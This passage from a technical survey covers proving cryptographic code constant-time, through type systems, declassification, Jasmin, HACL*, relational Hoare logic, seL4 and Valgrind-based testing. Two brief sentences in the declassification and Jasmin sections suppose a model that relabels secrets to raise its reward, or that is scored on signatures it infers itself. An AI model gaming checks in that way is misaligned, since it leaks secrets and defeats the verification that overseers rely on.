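    if secret[k] != guess[k] then same := 0;
    k := k + 1
```

The 1996 language has no arrays, but Volpano and colleagues note that they are easy to add. An element's label combines those of the array and the index. If only `secret` has the secret label, the check fails at `same := 0`, a public assignment under a secret condition. The programmer can relabel `same` as secret, but then the loop condition is secret too, and `k := k + 1` fails for the same reason. If `k` also becomes secret, the program passes. It still stops at the first mismatch, so its running time reveals where that was. The typing proof is correct, but it covers only the values of variables, not running time.

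### The soundness theorem

Write μ and ν for two initial memories, each of which assigns a value to every variable. Suppose a well-typed command *c* ends in memory μ′ when it starts from μ, and in ν′ when it starts from ν. The theorem is:

if μ(*x*) = ν(*x*) for every variable *x* with label τ or lower, then μ′(*x*) = ν′(*x*) for every such *x*

With two labels and τ = L, this is the termination-insensitive noninterference of the previous section, so a program that hangs on certain secrets can still pass. The proof uses two lemmas: an expression of type τ reads only variables with label τ or lower (Simple Security), and a command of type τ cmd writes only to variables with label τ or higher (Confinement). The rest is an induction over the steps of the run from μ.

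Simple Security implies that the right-hand side of an assignment to a public variable reads only public data. The two memories agree on that data, so both runs store the same value. An assignment to a secret variable doesn't change any public variable.

If the condition of a conditional or loop is public, both runs evaluate it to the same value and take the same path, and the induction hypothesis covers what follows. If the condition is secret, the runs may take different paths, but by Confinement neither path writes to a public variable, so the public parts of the two memories remain equal. This argument is looser than the one for marked data in the previous section, which required both runs to take the same path.

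*A Correctness Proof for the Volpano/Smith Security Typing System* (Snelting and Wasserrab, 2008) gives a machine-checked proof of this result for a simple language with loops.

The theorem also made it safe to relax a rule. The type system accepts a program in which a branch under a secret condition creates a temporary variable with a public label and sets it to 1. The assignment looks like an implicit flow from the secret to a public variable, but the branch must be an H cmd, so it can't copy the temporary variable into any public variable that outlives it.

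### Harmless programs that fail

Other harmless programs do fail. The simplest has a secret `x` and a public `y`:

```
if x = 1 then y := 0 else y := 0
```

The final value of `y` is 0 whatever `x` is, so the program satisfies noninterference. The rules still reject it because both assignments are L cmds under a secret condition, and the rules don't compare the two arms. They also reject `y := x; y := 0` because they check each assignment separately, and the first one copies a secret into a public variable.

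Better rules can remove some of these false alarms, but not all. Suppose *c* is any program that has no inputs and doesn't read or write `x` or `y`. Then `c; y := x` leaks if *c* halts, and satisfies this form of noninterference if *c* runs forever. A checker that was right in every case could therefore decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which no algorithm can do.

Whether a rejection is a false alarm also depends on the policy. The program with identical arms does violate the constant-time policy, because it branches on a secret.

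The constant-time policy itself forbids some code that reveals nothing useful. Cryptographic programs often need a random number below some bound, and the usual method is rejection sampling, which draws numbers until one is small enough. The number of attempts depends on secret random draws, so the code isn't constant-time. An observer who counts the attempts learns only how many draws the program rejected, which doesn't help in guessing the one it kept. In *Leakage-Free Probabilistic Jasmin Programs*, Almeida, Firsov and colleagues (2025) used a separate proof in an interactive proof assistant to show that one such sampler's leakage reveals nothing secret, although the sampler breaks the constant-time rule.

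### Declassification

The repaired comparison ends with `diff == 0`, and `diff` is secret because it was computed from the stored password. The rules therefore make the answer secret too, so the login page can't act on it. Encryption has the same problem. A ciphertext depends on the key and the message, so the rules label it secret, even though the message was encrypted so that it could be sent over a public network.

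The programmer gets past this with an operation, often called `declassify`, that changes a label from secret to public. *Constant-time programming*, a guide for Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code, gives the one-time pad as an example. The program draws a random key as long as the message, combines the two with exclusive or, and declassifies the result. This is safe because the key is uniformly random and used only once, which makes every ciphertext equally likely for every message.

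The checker does not verify that argument. If the programmer replaced the random key with zeros, the "ciphertext" would be the message itself, and the checker would still accept the declassification. It would also accept a comparison that stops early and declassifies the result of each byte test, which reveals the information needed for the attack in the first section. Jasmin's documentation states that the checker doesn't try to prove declassifications valid and that each one must be justified by other means. *Towards a new generation of cryptographic software* (Schwabe, 2025) therefore describes each use as creating a proof obligation.

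Volpano and colleagues considered a similar cast that marks untrusted data as trusted. They concluded that it rules out their soundness theorem, and found it hard to describe what such a system still guarantees. Constant-time code keeps a conditional guarantee that two runs with the same public inputs produce the same leakage record if they declassify the same values. In effect, each declassified value becomes another public input. How much this guarantee protects depends on what those values reveal, and whoever wrote the declassifications is responsible for that, which might be a cryptographer with a proof or a model that has learned that relabelling a secret raises its reward.

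With declassification marks, a reviewer auditing a program for leaks at least has a short list of places to look, instead of having to read all of it.

### Tighter rules for constant-time code

To enforce the constant-time policy, a type system requires public labels for the condition of every `if` and `while` and for every array index and memory address. Stricter versions also require them for the operands of variable-time instructions. These rules are simpler than the original ones because no condition is ever secret, so the program-counter label is always public and implicit flows can't arise. The checker only has to track data flow, and soundness then follows from the previous section's argument for marked data.

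The early-stopping comparison now fails whatever labels the programmer gives to `same` and `k`, because its loop condition depends on the secret. The repaired version passes with `diff` labelled secret and `k` labelled public, and it needs one declassification at the end. A select between two values may depend on a secret bit, as long as it compiles to an instruction that doesn't branch.

The proof assumes that the program never reads outside its arrays. A read past the end of a public array might return part of a key, which the checker would label public. Denning listed unchecked array bounds as a limit of certification, and Jasmin's documentation tells users to establish memory safety first.

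### Secret integers in HACL*, FaCT and CT-Wasm

HACL* is a cryptographic library written in F*, a programming language whose type checker can also verify mathematical proofs about programs. Polubelova (2022) explains in *Building a Formally Verified High-Performance Multi-Platform Cryptographic Library in F∗* how the library handles secrets without special typing rules. Each integer type has a public and a secret version. The secret version is abstract, so programmers can use it only through a fixed list of operations. The list includes addition and multiplication, but no operation that turns a secret integer into a branch condition or an array index, so code that tries to use a secret integer as either doesn't type-check.

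For example, the function `eq` compares two public integers and returns true or false. `eq_mask` compares two secret integers and returns a third, whose bits are all 1 if the two are equal and all 0 if they are not. The programmer can use this result as a mask to select between values but can't branch on it. Division accepts only public integers. Multiplication also accepts secret ones, although its running time varies on some processors, and Polubelova leaves those cases for future work.

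Several projects, including Mozilla's cryptographic library and the WireGuard VPN, had adopted parts of HACL* by the time of Polubelova's thesis, and the survey *Formalization of security* (2026) describes the library as widely deployed. A tool translates the verified F* code to C, which doesn't have the secret types. The guarantee therefore holds for the machine code only if the C compiler preserves it, and ordinary compilers have introduced leaks into HACL* code.

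FaCT, a small language that Sunjay Cauligi and colleagues presented in 2019, also labels data as secret or public, but it permits an `if` on a secret. Its compiler rewrites the two branches as straight-line code with selects, so the programmer doesn't have to. The type system ensures that this rewriting is possible and safe. For example, code that runs only under a secret condition must not contain an array access that would be out of bounds if the program always executed it.

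CT-Wasm, which Conrad Watt and colleagues published in the same year, adds secret integers and secret memory to WebAssembly, the low-level code that web browsers download and run. The browser can check the labels before running the code, so the user needn't trust the compiler that produced it. CT-Wasm also restricts declassification to functions marked as trusted, so reviewers have fewer places to read.

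### Jasmin

Jasmin is the most actively developed of the specialised languages. Its programs are close to assembly code, with roughly one instruction per line, but have named variables, loops and functions. The messaging service Signal uses a Jasmin implementation of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on keys, meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Formosa Crypto's *Release 2026.03.0 of the Jasmin compiler* (2026) announced a new major version in March.

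Unlike the 1996 system, Jasmin's checker lets a variable's label change. After an assignment, the variable takes the label of the value assigned to it, so overwriting a secret with zero makes the variable public again. Fenton's trick with skipped assignments doesn't work here, because every condition has to be public. The checker treats everything that a program loads through a pointer as secret, so a programmer who knows that the pointer leads to public data has to add a declassification.

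Annotation takes little effort. Programmers write a signature for each function that other programs can call, giving the label of each argument and result, and the checker infers the signatures of internal functions. The checker can also infer signatures for the externally callable functions, but the documentation warns against relying on this in production. If a function branches on its key, the inferred signature makes the key public, and the function passes. The signature therefore has to come from someone who knows what should be secret, and a scorer that let a model write or infer its own signatures would check very little.

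The separate check for memory safety has been the slow part. According to Schwabe, Jasmin's older safety checker took a long time and often failed on safe code. In a newer approach, programmers state what each function requires and guarantees, and the tool proves assertions automatically where it can and leaves the rest for a proof assistant. Proving that the code computes the right function is much more work. Schwabe lists about nine papers and more than 30 collaborators for the verified ML-KEM project over almost six years.

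The typed code is fast. In Schwabe's measurements on an Intel 8700K processor, Jasmin's ML-KEM needed 1% more cycles than a leading unverified implementation to generate keys and 6% fewer to decapsulate (recover the shared key). On the newer 13900K, it needed 21% more cycles than the unverified code to decapsulate. Jasmin's figures include the overhead of protecting against one form of the Spectre attack, which the unverified code doesn't do.

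An optional check enforces the rule about variable-time instructions. Intel and Arm publish lists of instructions that are meant to take the same time whatever data they work on, even on future chips, if the processor is in a special mode. *Let's DOIT* (2025) extends Jasmin's type systems so that only these instructions may operate on secrets. For instance, a function that counts the leading zeros of a secret number passes the normal check but fails the optional one. Schwabe reports that the restriction is not a serious obstacle for most optimised code.

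### Does compilation preserve the proof?

The labels belong to the Jasmin source, while attackers observe the compiled program. To bridge the gap, someone has to prove that the compiler turns constant-time programs into constant-time programs. One way is to find, for each source program, a function *F* such that

Leak_compiled(*p*, *s*) = *F*(Leak_source(*p*, *s*))

for every public input *p* and secret *s*. If two source records are equal, the compiled records must be equal too. A compiler that replaces a select with a branch fails this test, because nothing in the source record determines the secret bit.

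Compilers work in many passes, and the proof needs such a function for each pass. *Structured Leakage and Applications to Cryptographic Constant-Time and Cost* makes these functions easier to define by replacing the flat list of observations with a record that follows the structure of the program. Researchers have proved preservation for a version of Jasmin and for a slightly modified CompCert, a verified compiler for C.

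Schwabe's December 2025 talk presents preservation as a feature of the Jasmin compiler. However, Arranz-Olmos, Grégoire and colleagues (2025), in *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM*, note that the preservation proof covers an older version of Jasmin and that nobody maintains it. Their own computer-checked proof shows that the current compiler preserves ML-KEM's correctness and its security against attackers who can have ciphertexts of their choice decrypted but can't observe timing or other side channels. The same team plans a type system for assembly code, which would make the preservation proof less important.

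So the constant-time guarantee for today's compiled Jasmin code depends partly on an old theorem and partly on the compiler's predictable design. Users can reduce the gap by running the checker on the output of a later compiler pass instead of the source. They also have to trust the formal description of the processor, and Formosa Crypto's March 2026 release notes mention a correction to the meaning of three x86 shift instructions.

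A preservation proof also covers only one leakage model. Modern processors guess the outcome of a branch and start executing before the outcome is known, and Spectre attacks exploit what happens after a wrong guess. Jasmin has a second type system to protect against these attacks. Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, in *Preservation of Speculative Constant-time by Compilation*, found well-typed programs that compiled to insecure code. In their example, a program stores a secret in one array and later contains a branch, never taken, that would read from a second array. Because the program never needs both arrays at once, the compiler gives them the same memory. If the processor wrongly guesses that the branch will be taken, it reads the secret. Arranz Olmos and colleagues changed the type checker to reject such programs and repaired all the implementations in Jasmin's cryptographic library,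 with little effort and no loss of speed.

### General-purpose languages

Almost fifty years after Denning and Denning's paper, the standard compilers for C, Rust, Go and Java still have no label for secret data. Programmers can get part of the benefit from a library that, like HACL*, wraps secret integers in a type that allows arithmetic but not branching or indexing. Schwabe points to Rust's `secret_integers` package as evidence that this approach works in Rust in principle. The ordinary Rust type checker, which developers run anyway, then catches accidental branches on secrets.

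The library can't control how its code is compiled. The Rust compiler treats a wrapped integer like any other integer and may turn a select on it into a branch. Programmers also have to unwrap the value wherever it enters code that expects plain integers, and each unwrapping is a declassification, whether or not anyone thinks of it as one.

In 2025 and 2026, programs in general-purpose languages benefit from information-flow types mainly by calling code that specialists wrote in another language. Firefox runs C code generated from F*, and Signal runs assembly code generated from Jasmin. The standard tools provide no typing proof for new cryptographic code that a developer or a model writes directly in C or Rust.

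## Proofs that compare two copies of a program: relational verification

Relational verification proves statements about two runs directly instead of relying on labels. It needs only a precise account of what each instruction does, so it works on C code and machine code, which have no labels for secret data. It can also accept harmless programs that a type system rejects, such as the one that sets a public `y` to 0 in both branches of an `if` that tests a secret. But a person usually has to supply part of the proof.

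### Two copies of a loop

By Clarkson and Schneider's reduction theorem, a two-run guarantee is an ordinary safety property of two copies of the program. On program text, the two copies form a product program with two versions of every variable. Take the repaired comparison from the first section, with a list `log` added to hold the leakage record:

```
k := 0; diff := 0; log := []
while k < n do
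    log := log + [more, k]
    diff := diff | (secret[k] ^ guess[k])
    k := k + 1
log := log + [done]
```

The entries `more` and `done` record the outcome of the loop test, and `k` is the position the program reads in both arrays. The length `n` and the guess are public.

The simplest product program is self-composition, which runs one copy to the end and then the other:

```
assume n1 = n2 and guess1 = guess2
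run the first copy, on secret1, k1, diff1, log1
run the second copy, on secret2, k2, diff2, log2
assert log1 = log2
```

If the assertion can never fail, the original program obeys the constant-time policy. Any verifier for ordinary programs can attempt this proof, but it needs an invariant for each loop. By the time the second loop starts, the first has finished, and the verifier knows only what the first invariant recorded about it. That invariant therefore has to give the whole contents of the log:

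log1 = [more, 0, more, 1, ..., more, k1 − 1] and k1 ≤ n1

The second loop needs the same invariant for its own variables. Both counters end at the same length, so the two lists match. The proof works, but automatic tools are bad at finding invariants like this one, which need a quantifier or a recursive definition to describe a list of unknown length.

The alternative is to run the copies in lockstep, one pass of each at a time:

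```
assume n1 = n2 and guess1 = guess2
set k1, k2, diff1 and diff2 to 0, and log1 and log2 to []
while k1 < n1 or k2 < n2 do
    assert (k1 < n1) = (k2 < n2)
    one pass of the first copy
    one pass of the second copy
log1 := log1 + [done]; log2 := log2 + [done]
assert log1 = log2
```

Now the invariant is just k1 = k2 and log1 = log2. It holds at the start. Each pass adds the same two entries to both logs, and since the counters and lengths are equal, the two loop tests always give the same result. The invariant doesn't describe the contents of the log or mention `diff` or the secrets.

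The same construction detects the leak in the early-stopping comparison, whose loop also tests whether `same` is still 1. With the guess "oaaa", after the first pass `same` is 1 in the copy whose secret is "oops" and 0 in the copy whose secret is "keys". One copy would continue and the other would stop, so the assertion inside the loop fails.

The choice of alignment, meaning which points of one run a proof pairs with which points of the other, matters even more when the loop computes something complicated. Suppose the loop also updates a public checksum with `h := h * h + guess[k]`, keeping only the lowest 64 bits. A lockstep proof adds the equation `h1 = h2` to its invariant. With self-composition, the invariant has to state the value of `h1` after `k1` passes. No simple formula gives that value, so the proof has to define the checksum again as a recursive function and reason about it.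 Nagasamudram, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) write in *Forall-Exists Relational Verification by Filtering to Forall-Forall* that when the copies run in sequence, the invariants have to "remember everything" about the first run.

Two runs of constant-time code with the same public inputs execute the same instructions, so they can always be aligned in lockstep. Other guarantees may need a looser alignment. Nagasamudram and colleagues give the example of a loop that does useful work only on every *n*th pass and idles otherwise, where *n* may differ between the two runs. Strict lockstep would pair working passes with idle ones. Their product program instead lets either copy run alone while it idles and pairs only the working passes, so simple equations are again enough for the proof.

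Sometimes no alignment of the two copies helps. For example, to prove that doing task *c* and then task *d* has the same effect as doing *d* and then *c*, a verifier has to compare copies that do the same work at different times. The user then has to describe in full what one of the tasks does.

### Relational Hoare logic

The standard notation for program proofs is the Hoare triple {*P*} *c* {*Q*}. It means that if condition *P* holds before *c* runs, and *c* finishes, then *Q* holds afterwards. In 2004 Nick Benton published a version for two programs, in which the conditions are about pairs of states:

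{*P*} *c*₁ ~ *c*₂ {*Q*}

This means that if states *s*₁ and *s*₂ together satisfy *P*, and running *c*₁ from *s*₁ ends in *s*₁′ while running *c*₂ from *s*₂ ends in *s*₂′, then *s*₁′ and *s*₂′ together satisfy *Q*. For secrecy, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the same program, *P* is the condition that both runs have the same public inputs, and *Q* is the condition that the observer sees the same thing in both runs.

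The rule for assignments gets the precondition from *Q* by replacing *x*₁ with *e*₁ and *x*₂ with *e*₂. If that precondition holds before both copies execute `x := e`, *Q* holds afterwards. If *P* guarantees that a condition has the same value in both copies, the rule for conditionals only has to cover pairs of runs that take the same branch. The simplest rule for loops is the lockstep argument above.

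These rules can show that the bitmask select from the first section is safe. Here is a version that reads its two options from memory and writes the result back:

```
log := log + [px];  x := mem[px]
log := log + [py];  y := mem[py]
mask := 0 - b
z := (y & mask) | (x & ~mask)
log := log + [pz];  mem[pz] := z
```

The addresses `px`, `py` and `pz` are public. The bit `b` and the values in memory are secret. The goal *Q* is log₁ = log₂, and the proof starts from the last line.

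1. Writing to memory doesn't change the log, but the entry added just before the write does. The logs agree afterwards if log₁ = log₂ and pz₁ = pz₂ beforehand.
2. The lines that compute `z` and `mask` assign to variables that this condition doesn't mention, so the condition stays as it is.
3. The two reads add the requirements py₁ = py₂ and px₁ = px₂.

The result is the triple

{log₁ = log₂, px₁ = px₂, py₁ = py₂, pz₁ = pz₂} select ~ select {log₁ = log₂}

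The secret bit `b` doesn't appear in the precondition, so the triple also covers a run with `b` = 0 paired with a run with `b` = 1. If a compiler replaced the select with a branch on `b`, the log would gain an entry for the branch's outcome. The backward step would then add the requirement `b₁` = `b₂`, which two runs with different secret bits don't meet.

A relational proof can also check a declassification, which a type system accepts unchecked. The comparison ends with the test `diff == 0`, whose answer the programmer means to release. The precondition can allow this release by requiring the two runs to agree on whether the guess equals the secret. The proof then has to show that `diff` is zero in one run exactly when it is zero in the other, so the invariant needs another clause, that `diff` is zero exactly when the first `k` bytes match. A programmer who released the result of every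 byte test instead couldn't complete the proof, because two wrong secrets both give the same final answer but can first differ from the guess at different bytes. The proof establishes that the program releases nothing besides the final answer, but someone still has to decide that releasing that answer is acceptable.

### Relational symbolic execution

The tool BINSEC/Rel needs no invariants because it follows the program only up to a limit. It works on compiled binaries, so it can catch leaks that a compiler introduced. In *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025) used the tool's second version to analyse proposed digital signature schemes.

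Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. A register may hold an expression such as *s* + 1, and the tool keeps a path condition, which states what must be true of the inputs for the program to have reached this point. In the relational version, both copies share one symbol *p* for each public input, but each secret has two symbols, *s* and *s*′. At every branch with condition *c*, the tool asks a solver whether there are values for which

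the path condition holds and *c*(*p*, *s*) ≠ *c*(*p*, *s*′)

The tool runs the same check on every memory address. If some values make the two copies differ, those values give a witness, a pair of concrete runs that breaks the policy. If no such values exist, the copies agree at this point and the tool continues.

In the early-stopping comparison, let *g* be the first letter of the guess. At the first byte test, the tool uses a solver to check whether (*s* ≠ *g*) can differ from (*s*′ ≠ *g*). The solver might return *g* = "o", *s* = "o" and *s*′ = "k", the first letters of "oops" and "keys". In the repaired comparison of two four-byte strings, no loop test or address contains a secret symbol, so the tool reaches the end without finding a difference. This proves the policy for all four-byte secrets and guesses, but not for five-byte strings.

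A branch on `secret ^ secret`, which sets off a false alarm in a checker that follows marks, causes no trouble here, because the solver can work out that the value is zero in both copies. (All the BINSEC/Rel2 alarms that Adjonyo and colleagues checked by hand were real violations of the policy.)

If the tool finds no witness, it reports that the program is correct up to a certain number of instructions. Adjonyo and colleagues note that for cryptographic code, this bound often corresponds to a certain key size. Most schemes have only a few key sizes, so a bounded proof can cover every case that matters in practice. The harder problem is exploring all the paths within the bound, because each branch on public data can double their number.

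Setting up the tool also takes work, since the starting state needs consistent values for pointers, code addresses and libraries. Adjonyo and colleagues ran each program in a debugger up to the call to its signing function, saved the memory, and then replaced the key with symbols. To find bugs quickly, they fixed the public inputs to particular values and treated only one byte of the key as secret. They also replaced memory allocation and the processor's encryption instructions with stand-ins, and stopped each analysis after 30 minutes. They point out that a run without alarms under these settings does not show that the code is free of violations. With other settings, the tool can produce a bounded proof.

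### The seL4 kernel

Relational proofs also exist for much larger programs, but they have taken years of work. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved an information-flow guarantee for the seL4 operating-system kernel, the part of the system that runs with full privileges and keeps other programs apart. seL4 is very small for a kernel, with 8,830 lines of C. An administrator divides the rest of the software into partitions and sets a policy for which partitions may send information to which others. The proof assumes that all the software in the partitions is malicious, works together, and knows everything except the contents of the other partitions.

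Their version of noninterference, which they call nonleakage, compares two possible states of the whole machine. Suppose the two states agree on the scheduler's data and on the contents of every partition that the policy allows to influence partition *p* during the next *n* steps. Then *p* has the same contents in both after *n* steps. This is equivalent to a condition on single steps:

if two reachable states agree on *p*, on the scheduler and, where the running partition may send information to *p*, on the running partition as well, then they still agree on *p* after one step

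This is a lockstep argument like the one for the loop, but each "pass" can be a whole system call. For cases where the running partition may send to *p*, Murray and colleagues used relational rules in Benton's style and a program that generates the conditions to prove.

Murray and colleagues applied these rules to a 4,970-line version of an abstract specification rather than to the C code. An earlier project had proved that the C code refines this specification. Refinement can break a hyperproperty, so they chose a form of noninterference that refinement preserves, which means the guarantee carries over to the C code. They estimate that working on the specification reduced the effort about tenfold, but this approach depends on the earlier correctness proof, which took around 25 person-years.

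The proof revealed no leaks that required changes to the kernel's code, although the team had to add a scheduler that gives each partition fixed turns. It also showed that partitions must not share certain features. For example, destroying a one-way channel can be noticed at both ends, so the receiver could use it to signal back to the sender. The theorem therefore assumes that nobody can destroy channels between partitions. It also requires the administrator to turn off all interrupts except the timer's and to stop devices from writing directly to memory.

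Murray and colleagues assume that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code are correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that the kernel's binary correctly implements the C code, which addresses the assumption about the compiler.

The seL4 theorem does not cover timing channels, except that its model lets every partition count timer ticks. A partition can delay the next one by making a system call just before its turn ends, and the next partition can measure the delay. Murray and colleagues leave a general solution to later work and argue that nobody can fully eliminate timing channels on modern commodity hardware. The theorem and the constant-time policy therefore cover different leaks, and a program running on a kernel that satisfies the theorem could still leak its own key through its running time.

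### Amazon's assembly routines

The largest effort to prove constant-time behaviour on machine code is at Amazon. AWS Labs' *s2n-bignum* is an assembly-language library for ARM and x86 processors that does arithmetic on the very large integers used in cryptography. Each function has a proof of correctness in HOL Light, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof is about the bytes of the compiled object file, so it doesn't depend on a compiler or assembler, though it does depend on a formal model of how the processor executes each instruction.

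AWS Labs treats the declared sizes of the numbers as public and their values as secret, so a number with many leading zeros is treated like any other number of the same declared size.

To prove that routines obey the constant-time policy, Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, added a list of events to the processor model. Each read or write adds its address and size to the list, and each branch adds its origin and destination. The theorem for a routine is a relational triple:

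if two machine states both satisfy the routine's precondition and agree on all public data, including the events so far, then after the routine has run from each of them, both satisfy its postcondition and their event lists are equal

The triple also lists which registers and memory locations the routine may change.

A machine-code program has no marked end and may pass the same instruction many times, which causes a difficulty that doesn't arise in the loop example. Mazzucato and colleagues give a loop that increases a register to 3. At one instruction inside the loop, the register is eventually 2 and also eventually 3. If a triple meant only that the postcondition holds eventually, a verifier could prove each statement separately and then wrongly conclude that the register is 2 and 3 at once. Their triples therefore specify exactly how many steps each run takes.

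They also used the method from the first section that replaces pairs of runs with a function *f* from public inputs to event lists. For the comparison loop, *f* gives the same explicit list that self-composition needed and lockstep avoided. Writing out this list can be worthwhile in HOL Light because the proof steps through the routine once instead of twice, and it can be merged with the correctness proof, which goes through the same steps.

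| Routine | Instructions | Correctness only | Constant time only, with two runs | Correctness and constant time together, with *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `bignum_copy` (copies a number) | 16 | 180 lines | 276 lines | 277 lines |
| `bignum_inv_p25519` (modular inverse) | 1,033 | 2,303 lines | | 2,633 lines |

For the inverse routine, proving constant time added 330 lines to the proof, or about 14%. Most of these lines spell out *f*, whose list contains 90 memory events, and Mazzucato and colleagues plan to generate it automatically. The increase is small because the correctness proof already existed, so it gives little indication of the total effort for code without one. Amazon Web Services (2024) put the work of implementing and integrating two widely used elliptic-curve schemes, with formal proofs of correctness, at one person-year.

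The theorem doesn't cover several sources of leaks. Variable-time instructions, such as division and floating-point operations, have no defined behaviour in the model and don't appear in the event lists. Mazzucato and colleagues leave Spectre attacks to future work. AWS Labs avoids instructions known to take variable time, but says hardware makers give no absolute guarantee about the timing of the others, except on ARM processors in a special mode.

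The published case studies prove constant time for only these two routines, while the library had 615 routines with correctness proofs. In October 2025 the project still described constant time as a design rule that no tool had rigorously checked.

Amazon has since applied the method to newer cryptographic standards. Amazon Science's *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon* describes mlkem-native, an implementation of ML-KEM that is now part of Amazon's main cryptographic library. Most of it is in C, with assembly routines replacing the slowest parts. Kostic and Chapman (2026), in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, count 36 HOL Light proofs for the assembly routines of ML-KEM and 27 for those of ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. They say these proofs cover correctness, memory safety and constant time. However, the paper's abstract calls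 the constant-time proofs "ongoing work", so the count may include routines whose constant-time proof is unfinished.

The C code has 384 proofs of its own from an automatic tool, but they cover memory safety and arithmetic overflow, not timing. Amazon Science also says people have to check by hand that the C proofs' assumptions match what the assembly proofs establish.

Kostic and Chapman wrote all the ML-KEM assembly proofs by hand. With drafts from an AI model, they needed two weeks for the two main transforms of ML-DSA and one week for its sampling routine.

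Relational triples can also compare two different programs. Amazon's engineers write a clear version of a routine and prove it correct, and a tool then rearranges its instructions to make it faster. Mazzucato and colleagues proved that the clear and fast versions give the same results for 15 pairs of routines, using 19,000 lines of proof. The faster elliptic-curve arithmetic increased throughput by up to 38%. This kind of proof shows that the fast version is also correct, but a separate proof is needed to show that it is constant-time. Mazzucato and colleagues' own example of two equivalent programs is an early-stopping comparison and its constant-time replacement, which return the same answers although only the early-stopping one leaks.

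### Guarantees that require a matching run

All these proofs establish "for all, for all" properties. Possibilistic noninterference, a two-run property related to generalized noninterference, is a "for all, there exists" guarantee. It requires that any public result a program can produce with one secret can also be produced with any other secret.

A product program is poorly suited to checking this policy because it covers every pair of runs. If a program ignores its secret and prints a random number, two runs can print different numbers, so the assertion that their outputs agree fails even though the program satisfies the policy.

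Nagasamudram and colleagues solve this by filtering out the pairs that don't matter. Suppose the first copy outputs *x* and the second outputs *y*:

```
x := any number
assert there is some y with x = y
y := any number
assume x = y
assert x = y
```

The `assume` line discards every run in which the second copy made an unhelpful choice, and the final assertion holds for the rest. The `assume` line alone would be unsafe, because a user could write `assume false`, discard every run, and "prove" anything. The first assertion prevents this by checking that at least one suitable choice exists. If the second copy doubled its number before printing it, the assumption would have to be *x* = 2*y*. The first assertion would then fail for odd *x*, as it should, because the second copy couldn't print odd numbers.

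The second copy must also finish whenever the first does. The method therefore requires a number that decreases each time the second copy goes through a loop alone and can't fall below zero.

One of their examples uses both checks. The input `high` is secret, `low` is public, and the observer sees the final value of `x`:

```
if high != 0 then
    x := any number
    if x < low then loop forever
else
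    x := low; b := any number
    while b != 0 do
        x := x + 1; b := any number
```

Both arms can end with any value of `x` from `low` upwards, so the final value doesn't reveal which arm ran. The hard case in the proof is when the first copy takes the upper arm and the second takes the lower one. The product runs the first copy to the end. Then, each time the second copy chooses `b`, the filter keeps only the choice *b* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is the number of passes still needed. This number falls by one on every pass, so the loop stops exactly when *x*₂ equals *x*₁. The whole proof needed 17 annotations and 2.0 seconds of computing time.

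The transformation adds the checks automatically and leaves an ordinary "for all, for all" problem for existing tools. Nagasamudram and colleagues proved the method sound and checked the proof by machine. They verified 53 examples, 45 of them in under ten seconds. Most were artificial programs of about ten lines. A few were around 40 lines long and worked with linked data structures, and the slowest of these took 55 minutes.

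For several of the examples, Nagasamudram and colleagues also give annotation counts for the "for all, for all" version, and the numbers are nearly the same. In one case the user needed 25 annotations instead of 23. The counts are close because the user supplies the matching run through the alignment and the filters. A model checker has to search for that run, and model checking becomes exponentially harder with each switch from "for all" to "there exists". They didn't measure how long people take to find the alignments and filters.

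## Evidence from running the program: taint tracking, trace comparison and timing

Several kinds of tool need little more than a compiled program and some test inputs, so a developer can use them without a typed language or invariants. Taint trackers mark the secret and follow it through a single run. Trace comparison tools record a few runs with different secrets and look for differences. Timing tools measure many thousands of runs and compare the timings statistically.

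### Marking secrets as uninitialised memory

Valgrind runs a compiled program while adding checks to its instructions. C programmers use one of its components, Memcheck, to find places where a program uses memory before giving it a value. Memcheck marks every uninitialised bit in memory and registers. When the program copies marked data or calculates with it, Memcheck passes the mark on to the result, but it warns only when a branch or a memory address depends on marked data.

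That is very close to the constant-time policy, as the programmer Adam Langley noticed. ImperialViolet's *Checking that functions are constant time with Valgrind* (2010) describes his patch, ctgrind, which lets a test mark a secret as uninitialised. Marking the secret doesn't change its value or what the program computes.

Langley tried it on the early-stopping comparison, using two 16-byte arrays with every byte set to 42, and marked one array as secret. The function compared all 16 bytes and correctly returned 1, but Memcheck still warned that a conditional jump in the line `if (a[i] != b[i])` depended on uninitialised data. Memcheck therefore found the leak in a single run with the right password. It also found a secret-dependent memory access in an OpenSSL function whose name ends in "consttime".

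Current versions of Valgrind let programs set these marks without a patch. BoringSSL's *Add start of infrastructure for checking constant-time properties* adds two macros to Google's cryptographic library, one to mark data as secret and one to declassify it. The macros do nothing in an ordinary build. TIMECOP packages the method for SUPERCOP, a benchmarking suite for cryptographic code, with the two operations named "poison" and "unpoison".

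### What one clean run covers

By the earlier argument about marked data, a run without warnings covers every possible secret for its public input. A run with a different secret could first diverge only at a branch or memory address that depends on marked data, and Memcheck would have warned about that. The tester can therefore use a 16-byte password of all zeros instead of a random one, and one clean run covers all 2^128 possible passwords.

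The argument requires the tester to fix or mark everything that can vary between runs, including random numbers, and to mark everything secret. *Testing constant-timeness using Valgrind*, from neuromancer.sk, describes applying the method to NSS, Mozilla's cryptographic library. The tester marked private keys and random nonces (numbers used once per signature) but not the messages to be encrypted, so a clean run would not rule out leaks of those messages.

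The check also depends on Memcheck passing on every mark it should, and nobody has proved that it does. Memcheck warns only about branches and addresses, so a program that divides by a secret can pass the basic check. *I'm writing software. What can I do to protect against timing attacks?*, on timing.attacks.cr.yp.to, says that division takes variable time on typical processors and that multiplication does on some. According to Adjonyo and colleagues, a recent extension of TIMECOP looks for such instructions.

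The largest gap is that a run can miss leaks that occur only with other public inputs. A comparison might handle 16-byte strings safely but fall back on the early-stopping loop for 15-byte ones, and a clean run on 16 bytes would not test the fallback. Langley argued that cryptographic functions contain so few branches that a typical input often exercises every instruction. That is plausible for the core of a cipher but much less so for code that parses keys or handles errors.

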